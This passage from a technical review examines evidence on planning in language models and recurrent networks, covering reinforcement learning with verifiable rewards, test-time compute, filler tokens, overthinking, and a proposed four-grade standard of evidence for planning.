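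The wording of a problem also affects how hard it is for a language model, but not for a classical planner. In *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026) gave Qwen 2.5-72B, an older model, 40 small Blocksworld problems and gradually replaced the names of actions and relations with nonsense. Its success fell from 67.5% to 40%, even though the shortest plans stayed the same. The problems' structural difficulty was easy to estimate with a classical formula that ignores everything an action undoes, which ranked them almost in order of their shortest plans, with an average correlation of 0.93.

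The older model solved about 41% fewer problems when the names changed. In Corrêa and colleagues' tests, DeepSeek-R1 also solved 41% fewer, GPT-5 26% fewer and Gemini 3.1 Pro 6% fewer. The two studies used different tasks, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but in the second study the stronger models depended much less on familiar words. Gemini also wrote considerably more when the names were scrambled, which suggests that it was reasoning explicitly instead of relying on recognition.

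### Does reinforcement learning create the ability?

Developers usually use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards to train models to reason. The model writes its reasoning and an answer, and a program checks the answer and gives a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Training then makes the rewarded texts more likely. DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, made the method famous because its developers reported that habits such as checking and revising its own work arose from the reward alone.

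In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) challenged the idea that these abilities were new. They compared base models with versions trained by reinforcement learning, using pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. The trained versions did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds. On one set of maths and science problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9% ahead at 128 attempts.

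Training can raise a model's average success rate while reducing the share of problems it solves in many attempts. Suppose a base model solves each of two problems in 2% of its attempts, and training raises its success rate on the first to 90% but lowers it on the second to zero. The average success rate rises from 2% to 45%, but the share of problems solved within 256 attempts falls from about 99% to 50%.

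Lucky guesses don't seem to explain the base models' success. Yue and colleagues read a base model's reasoning on 25 of the hardest school maths problems it had solved, and found at least one sound solution for 24. On harder competition problems, they also found long answers in which the base model reflected on its own work. They picked these answers by hand from 2,048 attempts, so base models can reflect this way before reinforcement learning but may do so rarely.

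Small models don't seem to gain much from changing course while reasoning. *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models* (2026) found such changes in only about 1% to 8% of attempts. In one test of a seven-billion-parameter model, a second try succeeded 26% of the time when the first included a change of course and 67% when it didn't. The model may change course more often on problems it can't solve, but a phrase such as "wait, let me reconsider" is not proof of useful self-correction.

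Training can also teach a model to backtrack directly. *Search, Fail, Recover* (Beresnev, Makharev and colleagues, 2026) turned a model's failed attempts into training examples that point back to the last position from which it could still succeed. On a task where the model sees only the exits from its current location, this raised the share of problems solved by 72.7 percentage points compared with training on correct solutions alone. In Blocksworld the gain was 13 points. Correct solutions contain no dead ends, so a model trained only on them gets no examples of how to leave one. In these tests, though, a program outside the model carried out each return to an earlier position.

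Several studies disputed the conclusion that reinforcement learning can't extend what a model solves. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracked problems that a base model had failed in all 256 attempts, and found that some became solvable during ordinary training. At the same time, the model lost the ability to solve other problems, so the total could fall even as it gained new abilities. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) traced such losses to problems that the base model rarely solves, and recommended not changing the model's behaviour on them. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) avoided the trade-off by adding guidance from a teacher on problems at or beyond the model's limit. Success rates improved whether the model had one attempt or 256, but some of the new ability presumably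 came from the teacher.

The two sides disagree less than they seem to. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that training on simple skills can produce long solutions that the base model never wrote. Suppose a problem has 20 steps and the base model gets each right half the time. It solves the whole problem about once in a million attempts. If training raises its accuracy on each step to 95%, it solves the problem 36% of the time. The base model could already do each step, but for practical purposes the complete solution is new. This matters especially for planning, because plans are long and one wrong step can ruin them.

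*RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) found that the training changed which outputs models produce but not how they represent arithmetic errors internally. This is consistent with training making existing skills more reliable, although the finding concerns arithmetic errors rather than planning. A survey, *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), concludes that the outcome of training depends on how close the base model already is to solving a task. A model that never reaches a correct answer receives no reward to learn from, and networks face the same difficulty on star graphs without easier examples.

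Most of this evidence comes from maths. In the Apple study, reasoning and non-reasoning models did about equally well on one familiar set of maths problems when they could make many attempts with the same total number of tokens. On moderately hard puzzles, the reasoning models still did better. Training to reason may therefore add more to planning than the maths results suggest, though a few puzzles and two pairs of models aren't enough to be sure.

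### Parameters or time

If written steps can partly substitute for a larger model, developers can choose whether to spend compute on more steps or more parameters. Snell and colleagues made the influential case for more steps in 2024. As Bohnet and colleagues summarise it, adjusting test-time compute to the difficulty of each question can improve results more than adding parameters. Jones had found a similar trade-off in Hex, where more search during play could replace some training.

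Later results support adjusting the amount of reasoning to the problem. In the Apple study, models often found the answer to an easy puzzle early but kept exploring wrong ones, while on the hardest puzzles they settled on an early mistake and used up their remaining tokens. A model that judged difficulty well would stop sooner on the easy puzzles. More tokens would help on the hardest ones only if the model used them to try something different.

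The benefit also depends on whether the model has learned the relevant facts, since extra steps can help it connect facts it has but can't reliably supply ones it never learned. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) reports that turning on written reasoning raised GPT-5's accuracy by 21.3% on short factual questions and by 50.3% on questions that require combining several facts. Part of the second gain came from the model answering more often, since with minimal reasoning it had declined 75% of those questions. The paper also reports that increasing the amount of reasoning further was not yet effective for such tasks.

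## What does a gain from extra thinking time show?

Guez and colleagues counted a benefit from extra thinking time as one of three behavioural signs of planning. A planner with more time can follow its plans further or check more of them, so it should do better. But a gain does not establish planning if a system that doesn't plan would also gain. In *Reading Between the Dots* (2026), Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks found that putting meaningless dots before a language model's answer made it better at adding a number to a recalled fact, a task that involves no sequence of actions.

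### Four rival explanations

A network might benefit from extra thinking time simply because information about a distant box takes time to reach the player's square. Researchers could test this with levels that require information from a distant object but no look-ahead, such as a level where a coloured square in the far corner shows which of two boxes to push. If extra time helped just as much on these levels, the time information takes to spread would be enough to explain the gain.

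Signal travel time probably explains little of the DRC's gain from extra thinking, since a signal can already cross almost the whole board during a single move. Yet the longest corridors in the experiment by Bush and colleagues took three thinking steps, or 27 more layers. Those corridors had to bend to fit on the board, and when a signal has to follow the walkable squares, spreading along them is part of working out the route. A fair control would keep the straight-line distance fixed and vary the walking distance.

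Extra thinking time may also help by letting the network's internal state settle. A DRC starts every level with a blank memory, and the first few rounds of computation might only bring that memory into the range where the network works well. Researchers could test this by letting the network spend its thinking steps on an empty board before showing it the level. If the gain remained, it would not come from working on that level.

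A third explanation is resampling, where more attempts raise the chance of a lucky one. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, at least one of n independent attempts succeeds with probability

1 − (1 − p)^n.

Making many attempts helps only if something picks out the successful one. A model that does this itself, by predicting where each attempt would lead, is searching in the sense used here. Resampling therefore explains the gain without planning mainly when an outside checker or a vote selects the attempt. To control for resampling, an experiment can divide the same amount of computation among many short, independent attempts and select from them in the same way.

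Mirtaheri, Edelman and colleagues (2025), in *Let Me Think!*, ran this comparison on graphs in which a model must find which of two targets it can reach. At each junction, a short path and a longer one both lead to the next junction, and a third path is a dead end. They trained small transformers on different kinds of written reasoning. A model trained on records of depth-first searches, including wrong turns, solved every graph with five junctions, while one trained only on shortest paths solved none.

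A walker that picks an untried branch at random follows the shortest path through d junctions with probability 1 / (3 × 4^(d−1)), which is one in 768 for d = 5. Models trained on shortest paths matched this accuracy, so they were apparently guessing at each junction. When the researchers drew many attempts from such a model and kept any valid path, success rose as expected for independent attempts. At one in 768, a 90% chance of success would take nearly 1,800 attempts. The search model needed one long attempt, so luck can't explain the benefit of longer reasoning here.

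Resampling may explain more of the gain in other cases. *Does Thinking More always Help?* (2025) tested a reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters on maths problems and prompted it to keep thinking after it would have stopped. The extra thinking made its answers more varied, and the paper attributes most of the early gain to this variety. If a model's usual answer is wrong, more varied answers will include the right one more often. With still more thinking, the answers varied so much that accuracy fell.

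Extra tokens may also add parallel computation without adding reasoning. To test this, researchers can keep the tokens and remove the reasoning.

### Thinking in dots

Filler tokens are meaningless tokens, such as a row of dots, placed between a question and its answer. They give a model more positions at which to compute, but no written steps to read back. In *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024) trained a four-layer transformer with 34 million parameters on a puzzle called 3SUM. The task is to determine whether any three numbers in a list add up to a multiple of 10 in every digit position. In the list 31, 15, 42, 53, the last three numbers do, because their tens digits sum to 10 (1 + 4 + 5) and so do their ones digits (5 + 2 + 3).

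With 12 three-digit numbers, the model scored 100% when dots came before the answer. Without dots it scored 66%, close to guessing, even after training five times as long. With only six numbers, it could learn the puzzle with or without dots.

The dots help because the work is easy to divide among them. One dot can add a pair of numbers in one layer and look for a matching third number in the next. Twelve numbers form 66 pairs, and the dots can handle all the pairs at once. Accuracy fell as Pfau and colleagues let the final layer use fewer of the dots.

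The dots add no serial depth, because the model can process them in parallel, each through the same four layers. Pfau and colleagues explain that a transformer stays within TC0 even if the number of dots grows as a fixed power of the input length. Written reasoning can go beyond this limit because, unlike the dots, its text can change depending on what the model has computed.

The model also had trouble learning to use the dots. It succeeded when half of its training examples contained the written-out sums of all the pairs, which can be computed in parallel. When trained on dots alone, it did no better than a model without them. Training on written solutions whose later steps depended on earlier ones did not help either.

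A second puzzle shows that rereading a question can help. The prompt gave the model a list of scrambled numbers and explained how to unscramble them only at the end, too late for the model to process them on the first reading. The model scored 78.7% when it answered at once and 93.6% when the filler repeated the scrambled numbers, close to the 95.1% it reached with written reasoning. Neither puzzle involves choosing actions, so both show that a model can gain from extra thinking time without planning.

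### Filler in recent models

GPT-3.5 and Claude 2 gained nothing from filler tokens on ordinary tests in 2023, as the post *llms are mostly not helped by filler tokens* reported. Later models do gain, without special training. According to Brauer and colleagues, Ryan Greenblatt found that 300 counting tokens ("1 2 3 …") raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy from 18% to 34% on questions that chain three facts. Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026) note in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* that Greenblatt also found gains from repeating the question.

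The size of the effect varies widely. Brauer and colleagues ran the first three tasks below, and Baherwani and colleagues ran the last two.

| Task | Model | No filler | With filler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solving a chain of equations | DeepSeek V3 | 31.1% | 61.0% |
| Solving a chain of equations | Kimi K2 | 18.4% | 36.4% |
| Adding a given number to a recalled fact | DeepSeek V3 | 54% | 72% |
| Adding two recalled facts | DeepSeek V3 | 21.1% | 24.1% |
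| Arithmetic with five to seven operations | Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.8% | 57.0% |
| Arithmetic with five to seven operations | DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.5% | 32.7% |
| Multiplying four-digit numbers | Claude Opus 4.5 | 71.8% | 81.8% |
| Multiplying four-digit numbers | GPT-5.2 | 33.2% | 30.9% |

The gain disappeared when Brauer and colleagues put the filler before the question. This is evidence against settling, because the model had the same number of extra tokens but had not yet received the question.

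Intermediate results were also readable from the activations at the dots. When DeepSeek V3 correctly added the atomic numbers of two elements, the first number appeared at the early dots, the second at later ones and the sum just before the answer. When it got the answer wrong, the two numbers were still there but the sum was missing.

To test whether the model used this information, the researchers copied the activations at the dots from one question into a second question that had the same number to add but a different fact. The first question's answer rose from about 96th to 11th place in the model's ranking of possible outputs, and it became the model's answer in 13% of cases.

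On the chain of equations, the intermediate results formed in the same layer-by-layer order with filler as without it, but they were spread across more positions. When the model wrote out its reasoning, each result formed just before the model wrote it down. Filler therefore seems to allow more parallel computation within a single pass without adding sequential steps, as the theory predicts.

Baherwani and colleagues blocked attention from the filler to everything before it, including the question, and the filler still improved Qwen3-235B's multiplication when the prompt had no worked examples. The model can't have used the filler to work on the question, so this gain needs a different explanation. The researchers suggest that the filler changed the positions of the other tokens or how the model divided its attention.

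The choice of filler matters too. Random numbers and digits of pi made this model worse when it had no worked examples and better when it had ten. Lists of animals or colours reduced a larger Qwen model's multiplication accuracy from about 90% to nearly zero, because the model wrote long answers instead of short ones. Anyone who attributes a gain from filler to extra computation therefore has to check that the filler isn't also cueing the model to answer differently.

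Baherwani and colleagues also trained Qwen3-235B with rewards to choose its own filler. The model became more likely to solve a problem at least once in eight attempts, but barely more likely to solve it in a single attempt. They speculate that the model may use filler to explore several candidate answers internally, which would be a kind of search. More varied answers across the eight attempts would explain the result just as well.

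### When more thinking hurts

Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, built tasks on which longer reasoning makes models less accurate. In one, models must count the fruits in a prompt that mentions an apple and an orange alongside irrelevant statements about probability. Claude Opus 4 almost always answered correctly with little or no reasoning, but its accuracy fell to between 85% and 90% as its reasoning got longer. With five distracting statements, DeepSeek-R1 scored about 70% in its shortest answers and 30% in its longest.

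Opus 4's accuracy fell even when the researchers set how much it should think, but R1's fell only when they left the amount of thinking unset, sampled five answers to each question and ranked them by length. R1's longer answers may be a result of errors rather than their cause, because a model that has gone wrong may write more as it tries to recover. Longer thinking can also accompany better results without causing them, so forcing the network to wait in Sokoban is more informative than comparing games in which it happened to take longer.

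More thinking time can also make a model rely more on a bad rule. When Opus 4 predicted students' grades from their habits, longer reasoning led it to give less weight to study hours, the best predictor, and more to sleep and stress. Giving it examples with the correct grades largely fixed this.

Logic puzzles that require combining many clues come closer to planning. Opus 4's accuracy rose, fell and recovered as the researchers asked for more thinking, but when the model chose how long to think, its longer answers were less accurate. In the longest of these answers, the model searched more but directed the search badly, often trying one hypothesis after another and questioning sound deductions.

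Gema and colleagues found no such decline on standard arithmetic tests, and had to design tasks that produced it. A newer paper, *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking* (2026), found losses on existing benchmarks too. It tracked six models as they reasoned through four groups of benchmarks. On average, each model finished between 5.6 and 13.4 percentage points below its highest accuracy, and between 41% and 74% of the reasoning came after that peak. Choosing the highest of many noisy measurements probably exaggerates the loss, and most late steps changed nothing.

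*Thinking Past the Answer* (2026) separates reasoning that only wastes tokens from reasoning that turns a right answer into a wrong one. Only the second kind lowers accuracy, and a model that loses accuracy this way may still be planning. It may find a good plan early, then replace it because it judges plans badly. *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) cites earlier evidence that accuracy rises and then falls as reasoning gets longer. A study that tests only one amount of extra time could therefore find a gain, a loss or no effect in the same model, depending on the amount.

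### When extra time makes no difference

A system may plan and still gain nothing from extra time because it already takes the time it needs. Taufeeque and colleagues suspect that the benefit of forced waiting faded on medium Sokoban levels because their network had learned to take that time by pacing. Extra time may also not help if the system has already finished its plan or the problems are too easy. GPT-5.5 scored 99.8% on Baherwani and colleagues' arithmetic task without filler, so filler could raise its score by at most 0.2 percentage points.

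Some planners can't use extra thinking time. Waiting doesn't help a network without recurrence, and a looped model may have reached a state that further loops don't change. On long zig-zag levels, the DRC's plan fades before it reaches the end.

Reducing thinking time is often a better test of planning than adding it. Researchers could cut a model's written reasoning short or run a recurrent network for fewer rounds per move. If the system had been using that time to plan, its performance should drop most on problems where it needs to look furthest ahead.

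### Telling the explanations apart

Suppose three networks have the same success rates without extra time, but one plans, one resamples and one only needs to settle. The resampler makes one more independent attempt per thinking step, and a perfect checker picks out any successful attempt. The planner's and settler's figures are invented, while the resampler's follow from the formula above.

| Network | Look-ahead needed | No extra time | 2 thinking steps | 4 thinking steps | 8 thinking steps |
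|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner | 4 moves | 50% | 90% | 95% | 95% |
| Planner | 8 moves | 20% | 25% | 85% | 95% |
| Planner | 16 moves | 5% | 5% | 10% | 80% |
| Resampler | 4 moves | 50% | 88% | 97% | 100% |
| Resampler | 8 moves | 20% | 49% | 67% | 87% |
| Resampler | 16 moves | 5% | 14% | 23% | 37% |
| Settler | 4 moves | 50% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Settler | 8 moves | 20% | 30% | 30% | 30% |
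| Settler | 16 moves | 5% | 15% | 15% | 15% |

The settler is easy to recognise because it gains the same amount at every distance and then stops improving. The planner and the resampler are harder to tell apart because both need more time on harder levels. They look almost the same on levels that need four moves of look-ahead.

The resampler starts to improve with its first extra attempt, even on the longest levels. On those levels, the planner gains almost nothing until it has had time to look far enough ahead, and then it improves sharply. A study that allowed only two thinking steps would therefore find that extra time helps this planner least on the levels that need the most planning.

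Researchers can distinguish a planner from a resampler more clearly by choosing levels that have the same initial success rate but need different amounts of look-ahead. The resampler would do equally well on all of them, because its results depend only on that rate and the number of attempts. The planner would take longer on the levels that need more look-ahead. This comparison works best level by level, because averaging over levels with different delays can make a planner's sharp rise in success look gradual.

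Even if the gains follow the pattern expected of a planner, they could still come from the spread of information, which also takes longer over greater distances. Testing that explanation requires a separate control that holds the straight-line distance fixed.

### A standard of evidence

The evidence that a system uses extra time to plan comes in four grades, from weakest to strongest:

1. **It does better with more time.** This shows that the system can use the time. It could be settling, resampling or computing more in parallel.
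2. **The gain depends on the look-ahead required.** With enough time, the system should gain most on problems that it could not otherwise look far enough ahead to solve, and the gain should come later when they require more look-ahead. This counts against settling and, if the initial success rates match, against resampling.
3. **A readable plan improves during the extra time.** The plan should get closer to one that works, not just to what the system later does. This still leaves open whether the system uses the plan.
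4. **Changing the plan changes the behaviour.** Edits should lead the system to follow the altered plan, while random edits of similar size should do much less. Changing a predicted consequence is more revealing still, because a planner should then revise its plan.

All four kinds of evidence exist for the DRC, but most of the evidence on looped language models is only of the first kind. The filler experiments go further in one respect, because researchers have read and altered what models compute at the dots, though they found numbers and facts there rather than plans.

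A system can pass a later test without passing an earlier one. The Sokoban ResNets can't benefit from extra thinking time, but Bush and colleagues changed the behaviour of one of them by editing its plan. That is stronger evidence of planning than an unexplained gain from extra time.
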